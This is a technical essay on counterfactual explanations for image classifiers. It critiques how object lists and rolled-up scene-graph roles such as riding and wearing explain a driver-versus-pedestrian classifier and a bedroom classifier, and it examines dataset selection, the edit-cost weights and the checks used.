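# Relational concepts in explanations of image classifiers: how roles such as riding and wearing separate a driver from a pedestrian

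## Objects, roles and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "driver" or "pedestrian". Current classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody can tell from their internal numbers why a given picture got its label. A counterfactual explanation tries to explain the label without using those numbers, by naming a small set of changes that would have moved the picture to another class. These changes are easiest to follow when they involve things with names (add a helmet, take away the bed), and the simplest way to get named things is to list the objects in the picture. Listing objects works for many classes but fails for those that differ only in how the objects relate to one another.

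In one photograph of a street, a person wearing a helmet rides a motorbike. In another, the motorbike is parked, the person stands next to it, and the helmet hangs from the handlebar. Both photographs contain one person, one motorbike and one helmet, so neither listing the objects nor counting them distinguishes the two.

Now suppose a classifier labels the first photograph "driver" and the second "pedestrian", and someone asks what would have to change in the second to make it a driver. Edits to the list of objects can't answer this, because the two lists are already the same. Let c(x) be the list of objects in picture x. Any rule that decides the class from c(x) alone must give the same class to two pictures with the same c(x). Listing more objects helps only if the pictures happen to differ in one of them. If the first photograph has a petrol station in the background, for example, the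 lists differ, but the explanation would then cite the petrol station instead of what makes the person a driver.

### What goes into a description

*Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) reports the driver and pedestrian experiment. It takes its vocabulary from description logic, a family of formal languages for stating facts about things and their relations. A *concept* is a named kind of thing, such as Person, Motorbike or Helmet. A *role* is a named relation from one thing to another, such as riding, wearing or beside. Person(a) states that a is a person, and riding(a, b) states that a rides b. The order matters, since riding(b, a) would state that b rides a.

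A *scene graph* represents each object as a node and each role as a labelled arrow between nodes. An arrow and the two nodes it connects form a *triple*. The first photograph has the triples (person, riding, motorbike) and (person, wearing, helmet). The second has (person, beside, motorbike) and (helmet, on, motorbike). The two photographs have the same list of objects but different graphs. People can write scene graphs by hand, or a separate trained model, called a *scene graph generator*, can predict them from the image. In both cases, the classifier receives only pixels, not the graph.

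Formally, the *classifier* is a function F from images to class names. Someone with *black-box access* can give F the photograph of the parked motorbike and see the output "pedestrian", but cannot inspect F's layers. Dervakos and colleagues designed their method for this situation because, they argue, people outside research settings can rarely inspect a trained model's internals.

Black-box access to a classifier doesn't determine which inputs to give it. They use an *explanation dataset*, a collection of images that each come with a description. The classifier receives only the pixels, and the description is used for the explanation. The two photographs with their scene graphs would make a very small explanation dataset. The descriptions may not contain the names of the classes, which rules out explanations such as "it would be a driver if it contained a driver". The role "riding" is allowed,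 though it may not be much better, given how close it is to "driver".

A *counterfactual explanation* for a given image and a target class consists of another image from the explanation dataset, which the classifier puts in the target class, and a set of edits that turns the description of the given image into the description of the other one. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a concept or a role. The edits from the parked motorbike to the ridden one replace "beside" with "riding", delete the arrow from helmet to motorbike, and insert "wearing" between person and helmet. Each edit has a weight, and the method picks the target image whose edits have the lowest total weight.

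### Finding a picture or making one

On this definition, the counterfactual is an existing image, called a *retrieved counterfactual*. The method searches the collection and returns the image of the target class whose description is closest to the original's. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou et al., 2024) also retrieves its counterfactuals, but compares whole scene graphs. A *generated counterfactual* is a new image. To make one, someone alters the pixels of the parked-motorbike photograph so that the same person sits on the same motorbike in the same street, then gives the result to the classifier.

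The two support different conclusions. With a retrieved image, the classifier has labelled that image "driver", but nobody has tested whether the listed edits are the reason. The retrieved photograph shows another person on another day, perhaps leaning forward on an open road with no kerb in view, and if the description leaves those details out, any of them could have caused the label.

Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an example. A classifier labels an animal in a forest "wild animal", and the nearest "domestic animal" picture shows an animal in a bedroom, so the explanation is to replace Forest with Bedroom. They say there is no way to know whether this replacement would change the first image's class, because they cannot edit its pixels, and they suggest that users find pictures of wild animals in bedrooms to test. Yet their conclusion calls the explanations "guaranteed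 to be valid", since the edits always lead to a real data point. This does not guarantee what a reader will take such an explanation to mean, which is that this particular picture would have been classified as a driver if the person had been riding.

Generating a counterfactual image tests that sentence, but the edit may change more than the one thing intended.

### Why the smallest change to the pixels explains so little

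It is possible to skip descriptions and look for the smallest change to the pixels themselves. The recipe has a respectable origin. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people on the receiving end. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that £45,000 would have been enough. Finding such an explanation means solving

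$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

where x is the original input, y its class, x′ the changed input, y′ the class wanted, f the classifier and d a measure of distance.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the method for generating a counterfactual explanation also generates adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change too slight for a person to notice that makes the classifier confidently wrong. The method produces a reason when applied to a loan application, but when applied to the parked-motorbike photograph it produces a photograph that looks the same and is now labelled "driver". This raises the question of how one computation can produce both results.

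Wachter and colleagues had noticed the overlap between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and proposed two ways to distinguish them. The first was the distance measure, since work on adversarial examples tends to spread tiny changes over many pixels, while a good explanation changes few variables. Browne and Swift respond with an experiment by Su and colleagues, who altered a single pixel and in most cases got the network to switch to at least one other class. This change is visible and meets the requirement of changing few variables, but "this pixel should have been redder" still explains nothing. The second proposed distinction was that adversarial images are not possible pictures of the world. Browne and Swift find this unsatisfying, partly because other researchers have printed such images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled classifiers.

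Their own answer is semantics, meaning the link between a variable and something a person understands. Unlike income, the redness of one pixel means nothing to a person. What a person would consider relevant, such as someone sitting astride a machine, is spread across thousands of pixels that no small change will pick out.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses two different criteria to separate them. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual explanation need not be. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. One of Freiesleben's examples is a problem for the purely semantic view. A loan applicant claims two more pets than she owns, and the system approves her. The number of pets is as meaningful a variable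 as income, yet the false claim still tricks the system. Browne and Swift could reply that the trick explains that the bank's decision depends on the number of pets. That seems right, and it suggests that one account is about whether a change informs a person and the other is about whether the classifier has made a mistake.

For the two photographs, the changes that can be named are also the ones that change the correct label. Moving the person onto the motorbike is a nameable change that makes the correct label "driver" instead of "pedestrian", whereas speckling the pixels has no name and leaves the label as it was, since the person is still standing on the pavement.

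There is a gap between Browne and Swift's argument and the methods that cite it, however. They conclude that existing techniques would suffice if the classifier's inputs were themselves meaningful, or if researchers could find meaning in its hidden layers. Explanations from scene graphs do neither. They leave the classifier on its pixels and attach a meaningful description alongside. That makes the explanation readable, but it does not follow that anything inside the classifier corresponds to "riding". (Dimitriou and colleagues credit Browne and Swift with a formal proof that semantics separates the two kinds of example. What the essay contains is a formal equivalence between two computations, and then an argument.)

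### Riders and pedestrians in driving data

Datasets for training driving systems have to classify every person in the street as a rider or a pedestrian, because the two move differently. Rasch and Pai (2026) note in *MicroVision* that someone on an e-scooter can look like a pedestrian from afar but travel as fast as a cyclist.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran et al., 2016) gives the clearest written rule for separating riders from pedestrians. In its street scenes, which are labelled pixel by pixel, the class "person" covers "all humans that would primarily rely on their legs to move if necessary". "Rider" covers "humans relying on some device for movement", including motorcycles, horses, skateboards and wheelchairs. People pushing a bicycle count as persons, and so do people standing next to one "with both legs on the same side". The position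 of the legs lets annotators apply a rule about movement to a still image, and it is enough to classify the two photographs.

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 100,000 driving videos, also labels "person" and "rider" separately. A baseline model that labels every pixel scored 62.4 on persons and 22.1 on riders, where 100 means that the predicted and annotated areas coincide. Riders are also far rarer than persons, with about 1,000 riders and 24,000 persons in the tracking part of the dataset, so the gap does not by itself show that relations are hard for such models.

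Other datasets place the boundary differently. Rasch and Pai treat a bicycle and whoever is travelling with it as one cyclist, even while waiting at a red light, but treat someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and a separate bicycle. *DrivIng* (2026) lists "standing", "riding" and "pushing" as possible states of a cyclist, so a person pushing a bicycle remains a cyclist. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the LLVIP dataset puts everyone in one class, including riders and passengers.

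| Dataset | Someone riding a bicycle | Someone pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | rider | person |
| MicroVision | cyclist (bicycle included) | pedestrian, plus a bicycle |
| DrivIng | cyclist, riding | cyclist, pushing |
| LLVIP | person | person |

Annotators who follow the same rules apply the distinction quite consistently. Rasch and Pai had three annotators label the same 258 images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 for cyclists and 0.81 for pedestrians. The 2025 survey shows a mistake in another dataset, ECP, where a scooter rider is labeled "pedestrian" and the scooter is left out.

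These labels complicate the claim that a list of objects cannot tell the two photographs apart. If "rider" is on the menu of objects, the first list becomes rider, motorbike, helmet, and the lists differ. But the relation has not gone away. It has moved into the name of an object, and something gets lost on the way, because "rider" leaves open what the person is riding. The developers behind *Q-YOLOP* (2023), a detection system for driving scenes, ran into this in practice. Their task called for one box around each rider and vehicle together, BDD100K labels the two separately, and so they had to use a matching algorithm to work out which rider went with which machine. (A later method does something similar on purpose, by rolling a role and its target up into a label on the object that bears it.)

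In the experiments below, "driver" means someone riding a bicycle or a motorbike. Car drivers do not come into it.

### Three separate questions

A counterfactual explanation that adds "riding" is not enough to show that the classifier has learned what riding is. Supporting that conclusion requires answering three separate questions.

A class depends on a relation if the rule that sorts pictures into classes uses one. The Cityscapes class "rider" does so by definition. For "bedroom" this is much less obvious, since a bed in the picture is already strong evidence for the class.

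The annotations may not record the relation correctly. A person may plainly be riding a motorbike while the scene graph contains only (person, near, motorbike), or no relation between the two, and then no edit can mention riding. Conversely, a scene graph generator may record "riding" wherever it finds a person and a motorbike close together, even when nobody is riding.

Answering yes to the other two questions does not show whether the classifier uses the relation. Two classifiers could give the same label to every image in an explanation dataset even though one responds to the way a person sits astride a machine and the other to open road behind the person, if those two features always occur together in the dataset. The retrieval method compares image descriptions and uses only the classifier's label for each image, so it would produce the same explanations for both classifiers. The explanation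 "add riding" would then be wrong for the classifier that responds to the road.

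## A bedroom classifier explained by objects alone

A bedroom differs from a kitchen mainly in the objects it contains, so an explanation that only lists objects has a fair chance of working. In *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022) built a method that uses concepts but no roles, and tried it on a classifier that names the kind of place in a photograph. The same four researchers (Dervakos and colleagues, 2023) reported the bedroom results again with a simpler search and added a check on a second collection of images.

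The classifier came from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), who built a photograph collection called *Places*. They searched the web for names of places, each combined with adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny", and paid workers to reject photographs that didn't fit. The collection contains 10 million photographs in 434 categories, and they trained several networks on a version with 365 categories. Such networks are often wrong. On an earlier version with 205 categories, the best entry as of October 2016 ranked the correct category first for 64% of the test photographs.

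The Places dataset labels the place in each photograph, not the objects, so the explanations needed photographs from another source. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 everyday photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in which workers marked objects of 91 kinds, such as bed, dog and refrigerator. The list of objects marked in each photograph served as its description.

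### From a photograph to a list of edits

The 2023 version first runs the classifier on every photograph in the explanation dataset and finds, for every pair of photographs, the set of edits with the smallest total distance that turns one list of objects into the other. To explain a "bedroom" photograph with the target class "kitchen", it then only looks up the "kitchen" photograph at the smallest edit distance.

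Each edit has a weight based on a hierarchy of concepts. For COCO, the hierarchy is WordNet, a database of English words that places each concept under more general ones. Both papers explain the weights with a toy hierarchy in which cat and dog sit under mammal, ant sits under insect, mammal and insect sit under animal, and animal sits under a top node that covers everything. The weight of replacing one concept with another is the number of links on the shortest path between them, so it is 2 for cat to dog (up to mammal and down again) and 4 for cat to ant. The weight of inserting or deleting a concept is its distance from the top node, so it is 3 for adding a cat and 1 for adding an unspecified animal.

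The weight of each edit depends on where words sit in WordNet, not on how different two things look or how strongly the classifier responds to them. Adding an object also has a larger weight if WordNet has more levels above it. Dervakos and colleagues say that other measures exist and that theirs is not necessarily the best. They also let users set weights by hand. If the descriptions include people's ages, for example, a user can give the change from "old" to "young" an infinite weight, so that no one is advised to become younger.

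With the prices fixed, the method still has to decide which object turns into which. It first removes the objects that the two lists share. Then it pairs each remaining object in one list with an object in the other, or with nothing, so that the total is as low as possible. Computer scientists call this a minimum-weight matching in a bipartite graph (a graph with two groups of nodes and links only between the groups), and standard algorithms solve it exactly. Filandrianos and colleagues work through the change from {Cat, Insect} to {Animal}, which has these prices:

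| | Turn it into Animal | Delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 3 |
| Insect | 1 | 2 |

One object has to become the animal and the other has to be deleted. Turning the cat into an animal and deleting the insect gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4. Turning the insect into an animal and deleting the cat gives 1 + 3 = 4. The distance is therefore 4 either way, and a user who sees only one set of edits cannot tell that the other has the same total. The 2023 paper's claim that its explanations are "guaranteed to be minimal" is true of the distance, but several minimal explanations can still disagree.

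The 2022 version doesn't go straight to the nearest photograph but looks for the cheapest chain of photographs, with each step from a to b priced at

$$\frac{D(a,b)}{|F(a)-F(b)|}$$

where D is the cost of the edits and F(a) is the set of scores that the classifier gives photograph a, one for each class. A step is cheap if it changes few objects and changes the scores a lot. One chain led from "bedroom" to "computer room" in two steps, adding a person first and then two more people and two more laptops.

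### Counting edits over many photographs

A single explanation concerns a single photograph. To get a global explanation, Dervakos and colleagues collect the explanations for all photographs of the source class and give each concept y a score:

$$\text{Importance}(y)=\frac{|\{e_{x\to y}\in G\}|-|\{e_{y\to x}\in G\}|}{|G|}$$

The first term counts the edits that introduce y, by insertion or replacement, and the second counts the edits that remove it. |G| is the number of explanations. A positive score means that the edits tend to add y to reach the target class, and a negative score means that they tend to remove it.

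Filandrianos and colleagues give an example with three photographs and the target class "veterinarian's office". The first contains a cat and a dog, and the classifier already calls it a veterinarian's office, so it needs no edits. The second contains an insect, and its explanation replaces the insect with a cat and adds a human. The third contains a human and a sofa, and its explanation replaces the human with a cat and deletes the sofa. Two edits introduce Cat and none remove it. Cat's score is 2/3 in the 2022 paper, which divides by all three photographs. Dividing by the two explanations, as in the 2023 formula, would give 1. Sofa gets a negative score under either rule. Human gets 0 even though it appears in both explanations, because one adds a human and the other removes one.

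### What the bedroom edits were

For one bedroom photograph, with the target class "playhouse", the only edit was to add a child, and for another, with the target class "veterinarian's office", it was to add a cat. In both cases the method returned a photograph of another bedroom, which the classifier had misclassified. Dervakos and colleagues take the first case as a sign of a possible bias, namely that adding a child to a picture of a bedroom might make the classifier call it a playhouse.

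For the global explanations, they tried to guess the two classes from the most frequent edits alone. In the first chart, the edits mostly removed furniture, beds, animals and dogs, and mostly added home appliances and refrigerators. They correctly guessed that the source was "bedroom" and the target was "kitchen". In the second, the edits removed furniture, electronics and "kitchen", and added animals, cats and dogs. They would have guessed a kitchen as the source and a place with many pets as the target, but the source was "bedroom" again and the target was "veterinarian's office". They explain that the edits did not remove beds because the veterinarian's office photographs tended to contain beds too. The edits removed "kitchen" because some of the bedrooms were studio apartments with part of a kitchen in view.

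A user who worries about bias wants to know how often a cat in a bedroom leads the classifier to call the room a veterinarian's office. These edits don't measure that, because the method starts from a target class and finds how photographs in that class differ from the given one. Suppose there are 1,000 bedroom photographs and 200 of them contain a cat. The classifier calls 5 of those 200 a veterinarian's office and calls everything else a bedroom. Every photograph in the target class then has a cat, so each of the 800 bedrooms without one gets the edit "add a cat". Cat scores 800/995, or about 0.8, even though the classifier got 195 of the 200 bedrooms with cats right.

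One can tell these cases apart using the explanation dataset, by comparing how often the classifier labels a bedroom "veterinarian's office" when it contains a cat and when it doesn't. A stronger test is to edit the picture itself, which a later method, *V-CECE* (2025), does with an image-editing model.

### Which photographs went in

The way Filandrianos and colleagues chose their COCO photographs affects the results more than either paper acknowledges. They wanted restaurants and bedrooms, and since COCO doesn't label rooms, they selected by combinations of objects:

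| Purpose | Objects the photograph had to contain | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | dining table, person, pizza | over 1,000 |
| Restaurant | dining table, person, wine glass | over 1,200 |
| Bedroom | bed, person | over 1,300 |
| Bedroom | bed, book | over 800 |
| Bedroom | bed, teddy bear | over 300 |
| Puzzling cases | bed with a fork, spoon, wine glass or pizza | about 60 |
| Puzzling cases | dining table, bed | 170 |

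Every photograph in the collection therefore contains a bed or a dining table. Dervakos and colleagues describe the same two groups and report the same findings, so they probably used the same selection. An ordinary veterinarian's office, with an examination table and no bed, could be included only if a COCO worker had marked something in it as a bed or a dining table. The photographs in that class had beds because of how the collection was selected. Yet the 2022 paper lists as an insight that the classifier "expects veterinarian's offices to depict beds". Nothing in the experiment supports this, and if the collection had included real veterinarian's offices, the edits might well have removed beds.

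The finding about computer rooms has a similar problem. The edits towards "computer room" often added people but never laptops or computers. Filandrianos and colleagues first suspected a bug, then found that most of the photographs in that class showed people working in rooms that looked like laboratories, with no computers. They concluded that people influenced the classifier more than laptops did. But every restaurant photograph had to contain a person, and so did the largest group of bedroom photographs, while none of the combinations required a laptop. People would have been common in almost any target class, so the edits are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it may still be right.

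The "kitchen" removed in the edits from bedroom to veterinarian's office may not have been a room. COCO's category file, *panoptic_coco_categories.json*, has no object called "kitchen" and uses the word only for a group containing bottles, wine glasses, cups, forks, knives, spoons and bowls. The edits also removed "electronic", another COCO group name. If the group names ended up in the descriptions, deleting "kitchen" could mean taking a cup off the bedside table, and the explanation about studio apartments would account for a change that didn't happen. This is an inference from the names, though a fairly strong one. "Kitchen" is also one of the classifier's classes, and Dervakos and colleagues' definition keeps class names out of the descriptions.

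The same file has the label "person" but not "child", so the child in the playhouse example must have come from another source, perhaps the captions that accompany COCO photographs.

None of this touches the errors themselves. The classifier did call some bedrooms playhouses and veterinarian's offices, and the method found them.

### The check with Visual Genome

Dervakos and colleagues saw part of this problem, recognizing that a lopsided explanation dataset could produce the same edits as a biased classifier. To find out which was responsible, they repeated the bedroom-to-veterinarian task on Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 photographs with scene graphs written by people. The edits were much the same. They write that the classifier "gave very similar predictions for both datasets" and conclude that the biases lie in the classifier.

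This isn't good evidence, because the two collections aren't independent. Visual Genome consists of the COCO photographs that also appear in a public collection of 100 million Flickr images. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) reports that about 51,000 Visual Genome photographs, just under half, are also in COCO's captions dataset, and describes steps to keep shared photographs from leaking between training and test data. This is compatible with all of Visual Genome coming from COCO if the captions dataset covers only part of the 328,000 photographs that COCO's makers gathered, which seems likely.

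The classifier gives a shared photograph the same class in both datasets because the pixels are identical. Similar predictions on these photographs are therefore guaranteed, so this part of the check can't show where a bias comes from. Removing the shared photographs would have been easy, because Visual Genome's image records include a field for the COCO number.

Removing them would not have been enough, since the rest of Visual Genome was collected the same way. Lin and colleagues found that searching Flickr for "dog" mostly returned large, centred dogs, so to get everyday scenes they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and for combinations of a scene and an object. This makes some combinations more common in COCO, and so in Visual Genome, than in photographs generally. If cats on beds are one of these combinations, both collections have too many of them.

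The check does test whether the results depend on the annotation. COCO's workers chose from a fixed list and marked 7.7 objects per photograph on average, whereas Visual Genome's workers used their own words and described about 35. The edits were similar despite these differences, which suggests that the results don't depend on COCO's short list of objects. This is useful, but the paper draws a different conclusion.

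The 2022 paper has a better control, an experiment with computer-generated images of simple shapes. The dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, has a deliberate flaw. Images in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. Filandrianos and colleagues trained a network that reached 99% accuracy on images with the flaw. On the test images, its F1 score for this class, a measure that combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.27. They then drew explanations from the test images, and the three most important additions for moving an image into this class were "gray", "gray large cube" and "gray large". Since large cubes in the test images came in all colours, the grey couldn't have come from the explanation dataset and came instead from how the classifier assigned images to the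 class. For the bedrooms, the equivalent would be a collection in which cats are equally common in every kind of room.

Another option is to look at the classifier's training data. Dervakos and colleagues did this for a classifier that detects COVID-19 from recordings of coughs. The edits from "negative" to "positive" often changed the person's sex, and in the training data 42% of the women were positive, compared with 27% of the men. This imbalance is a plausible source of the bias, and it doesn't depend on the explanation dataset. However, the published scores are hard to interpret. Dervakos and colleagues call "symptom" the top insertion, but its score is −1.298, which means removal under their formula. Reversing all the signs would fix that, but then the edits from "negative" to "positive" would turn women into men, the opposite of what the training data would suggest.

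### When both classes contain the same objects

In each of these cases, one class has an object that the other lacks, such as a refrigerator, a cat or a grey cube. The two street photographs of the driver and the pedestrian contain the same objects. Once the method removes what their lists share, nothing is left to match, so the distance between them is 0. For the pedestrian, the 2023 search would therefore return the photograph of the driver with an empty set of edits.

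The 2022 score makes this worse. When D is 0, the step between the two photographs carries no penalty as long as the classifier's scores differ at all, so an empty explanation scores better than any non-empty one. A user can at least conclude from such a result that the descriptions leave out whatever separates the two photographs, but not what that is.

In a real collection, the lists would rarely match exactly, and the method would return incidental differences like the petrol station. Over many photographs, these would partly cancel out, and person and motorbike would score close to 0 because hardly any edit would add or remove them. A finer hierarchy of concepts would only change how much irrelevant edits count. Filandrianos and colleagues planned to add roles, among other things.

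## Drivers and pedestrians: adding roles to the description

In the bedroom experiment, an explanation could only insert, delete or replace objects. Another experiment in the same 2023 paper, headed "Testing the Importance of Roles", adds relations to the descriptions. Dervakos and colleagues chose two classes, "driver" and "pedestrian", and collected photographs in which both appear with a motorbike or a bicycle. They argue that telling these classes apart requires knowing how the person relates to the vehicle.

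### Collecting the photographs

The experiment needed photographs whose descriptions include relations. Visual Genome has scene graphs written by people, but Dervakos and colleagues found its roles too few and too inconsistent, since a role recorded for one photograph may be missing from the description of a similar one.

Missing roles can badly distort the explanations, because the method looks for the photograph in the target class with the closest description. Suppose a collection has 190 driver photographs, and in ten of them the annotators wrote that the person is near the motorbike but left out that the person is riding it. Those ten descriptions resemble descriptions of pedestrians, so they are the closest "driver" descriptions to many of the pedestrian photographs, and the search returns them repeatedly. Riding could then be almost absent from the explanations even though 180 of the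 190 descriptions include it.

So they made their own collection. They searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for images with combinations of keywords containing "people", "motorbikes" and "bicycles", kept photographs with Creative Commons licences, and sorted them into the two classes by hand:

| Class | With bicycles | With motorbikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (person on the vehicle) | 63 | 127 | 190 |
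| Pedestrian (vehicle parked) | 38 | 31 | 69 |

Dimitriou and colleagues, who reused the photographs in 2024, reverse the two pedestrian counts, giving 31 parked bicycles and 38 parked motorbikes. The total is 69 in both papers, but one of them must have swapped the counts.

These two classes leave out some awkward cases. As the paper describes them, neither includes anyone pushing a bicycle, a case that datasets for driving systems classify in different ways. Someone sitting on a parked motorbike could go into either class. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* has written definitions for cases like these, and its makers used them to guide the labelling and check its quality. The 2023 paper gives no such rule and no measure of agreement between the people who sorted the photographs. That probably made little difference, because the photographs were so clear-cut.

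### Why there are no cars

Dervakos and colleagues left out car drivers, although photographs of them are easy to find, because they wanted to avoid a role that names the class. The scene graph of a car driver might contain (person, driving, car), and the explanation would then be that a pedestrian becomes a driver by driving.

Excluding "driving" goes beyond their ban on class names, which only covers the word "driver". They were right to exclude it, since an explanation that used "driving" would be just as empty.

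But the same objection applies to the vehicles they kept. In English, people drive cars but ride motorbikes and bicycles, so the people in the 190 photographs would ordinarily be called "riders". If the class were called that, the reason for leaving out "driving" would also apply to "riding". The overlap is just as large when the class is called "driver", though it is harder to notice.

The photographs still needed descriptions, so the researchers generated them with RelTR, a ready-made scene graph generator. When Dimitriou and colleagues later ran RelTR on the photographs, it produced graphs with about ten objects and nine relations on average. A generator makes mistakes, but the same model describes every photograph, so similar photographs should at least get similar descriptions. Using a generator was also practical because most image collections outside research have no descriptions.

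### Turning relations into labels

The natural distance between two photographs' scene graphs is the lowest total weight of the edits that turn one graph into the other. Computing this exactly is NP-hard, and no known algorithm for such problems stays fast as the graphs grow. The method also needs a distance for each of the 33,411 pairs of the 259 photographs. Dervakos and colleagues therefore convert the graphs into sets, which they can compare with the kind of matching they used for the bedrooms.

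The conversion *rolls up* each role into the object that bears it. If object a has the role r to object b, and b is a C, then the label of a gains a new concept, written ∃r.C. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", so ∃ride.Motorbike applies to anything that rides at least one motorbike. In the paper's example, a cat eats a fish that is in water, and the graph becomes three labels:

{Cat, ∃eating.Fish}, {Fish, ∃in.Water}, {Water}

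Each label is a set of concepts, and the photograph is a set of labels. An arrow adds information only to the label of the object where it starts. The cat's label includes the fact that it eats a fish, but not that the fish is in water, and the fish's label contains nothing about the cat.

Unlike the class "rider" in the driving datasets, a rolled-up role keeps the vehicle, since ∃ride.Motorbike and ∃ride.Bicycle are separate concepts.

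The two street photographs from the beginning show how the comparison works. The person standing near the parked motorbike, with the helmet hanging from the handlebar, becomes

{Person, ∃near.Motorbike}, {Motorbike}, {Helmet, ∃on.Motorbike}

and the person riding it with the helmet on becomes

{Person, ∃ride.Motorbike, ∃wear.Helmet}, {Motorbike}, {Helmet}.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let every insertion, deletion and replacement cost 1, instead of taking the costs from a hierarchy of concepts. The method first works out the cheapest way to turn each label of the first photograph into each label of the second:

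| From the parked photograph | {Person, ∃ride.Motorbike, ∃wear.Helmet} | {Motorbike} | {Helmet} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Person, ∃near.Motorbike} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {Motorbike} | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| {Helmet, ∃on.Motorbike} | 3 | 2 | 1 |

It then pairs each label on the left with a different label at the top to make the total as low as possible. The best pairing matches person with person, motorbike with motorbike and helmet with helmet, for a total of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The next best pairings total 5. The three edits replace ∃near.Motorbike with ∃ride.Motorbike, insert ∃wear.Helmet, and delete ∃on.Motorbike from the helmet. Without the roles, the distance is 0.

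Replacing ∃near.Motorbike with ∃wear.Helmet and inserting ∃ride.Motorbike in the person's label also has an edit cost of 2, although "stop being near the motorbike and wear a helmet instead" is an odd instruction. This tie doesn't affect the global explanation, because the importance score counts only the concepts that the edits add and remove.

With real costs, whether the tie holds would depend on how the method assigns a cost to a rolled-up role. The paper defines the costs of changing a concept and changing a role as distances in a hierarchy, but its main text has no separate rule for ∃r.C, which combines the two. Adding the two distances would be one natural choice.

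Rolling up also makes some changes take more edits than they would on the graph. Changing a ridden motorbike to a ridden bicycle takes one edit on the graph, which renames a node. In the rolled-up version it takes two, because {Motorbike} becomes {Bicycle} and the person's ∃ride.Motorbike becomes ∃ride.Bicycle. The more relations lead to an object, the more edits it takes to rename it. This is probably an advantage for this experiment, because it makes the search more likely to compare a person near a parked bicycle with someone riding a bicycle than with someone riding a motorbike.

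Other information disappears altogether. Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* that rolled-up roles can't distinguish several objects of the same kind, so a person in front of a parked car may look the same as a person in front of moving ones.

### The edits from pedestrian to driver

Dervakos and his co-authors combined the edits for the pedestrian photographs into one chart for the change from "pedestrian" to "driver". The chart summarizes 69 comparisons, one for each pedestrian photograph, so it leaves out at least 121 of the 190 driver photographs.

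The main results, with the reasons that Dervakos and colleagues give for them, are as follows:

| Edit | Direction | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| ride wheeled vehicle | added most, by a very large margin | as expected |
| wear helmet | added | goes with the removal of hats |
| helmet | added, but less than "wear helmet" | in some driving photographs, the helmet was on the handlebars |
| wear hat | removed | complements the added helmets |
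| have seat | removed | a bicycle's seat is not visible while someone rides it |

"Ride wheeled vehicle" is the parent of "ride bicycle" and "ride motorbike" in the hierarchy, and its score is the sum of theirs. Adding them is reasonable because the sorting rule doesn't depend on the kind of vehicle, but some of the parent's lead over "wear helmet", a single role, comes from combining two roles.

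Riding comes close to defining the driver class. If the person in the parked photograph got on the motorbike and rode away, a photograph of them riding would belong in the driver class, whatever else it showed. Wearing a helmet doesn't determine the class, since someone riding without one is still a driver and someone wearing one beside a parked bicycle is still a pedestrian. Helmets appear in the explanations because many riders wear them.

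The method cannot separate these two kinds of edit, because it lists every difference between the two descriptions. If the nearest driver is wearing a helmet and the pedestrian is not, the list includes the helmet as well as the riding. A reader who takes the whole list as the reason for the class would conclude that helmets help make someone a driver, which is known to be wrong in this experiment.

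The search somewhat favours riders without helmets. Take a pedestrian photograph with the labels {Person, ∃near.Motorbike} and {Motorbike}, and again count each edit as 1. A photograph of someone riding a motorbike without a helmet is one edit away. If the rider wears a helmet, the photograph is three edits away, since the person's label gains ∃wear.Helmet and the helmet adds a label of its own. So whenever the collection has a suitable rider without a helmet, the search returns that one. Helmets were still among the main additions, which reflects the 259 photographs and their descriptions. Suitable riders without helmets may have been scarce, or their photographs may have differed in other ways.

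Going from a photograph with no helmet to one with a helmeted rider adds both "wear helmet" and "helmet", because the helmet on the rider's head is also an object in the graph. Helmets on handlebars are therefore not needed to explain why "helmet" is added. They also don't explain why "wear helmet" scores higher, since in the driving photographs they would add "helmet" without adding "wear helmet". A likelier reason is that some *pedestrian* photographs already contained a helmet that nobody was wearing, so the edits add only the wearing, as in the worked example. This is an inference from how the method counts, and someone could settle it quickly by looking at the photographs.

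Each replacement of "wear hat" with "wear helmet" counts as one removal and one addition, so the findings about hats and helmets are not independent either.

The "have seat" edit reflects how riding changes what is visible. A bicycle still has its seat while someone is riding it, but the rider's body hides the seat from the camera, and the generator describes only what it finds in the picture. The edit would make no sense as an instruction, because removing the seat from a parked bicycle would not turn the person next to it into a driver. But a classifier that works on pixels could well use a visible seat as a sign that nobody is riding, so the edit might be worth following up for a real network.

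The remaining edits were rare, and Dervakos and colleagues say that they could very likely be noise. To find out which ones are, someone could shuffle the 190 driver labels and 69 pedestrian labels at random among the photographs, look up the new explanations, and repeat this many times. Any edit that scores about as high with shuffled labels as with the real ones is noise. This test takes little computation, because the distances between photographs don't depend on the class labels and the method computes them only once. The paper doesn't include such a test, or a run on the same photographs with objects alone, which would have shown directly how much the roles contribute.

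### People did the classifying

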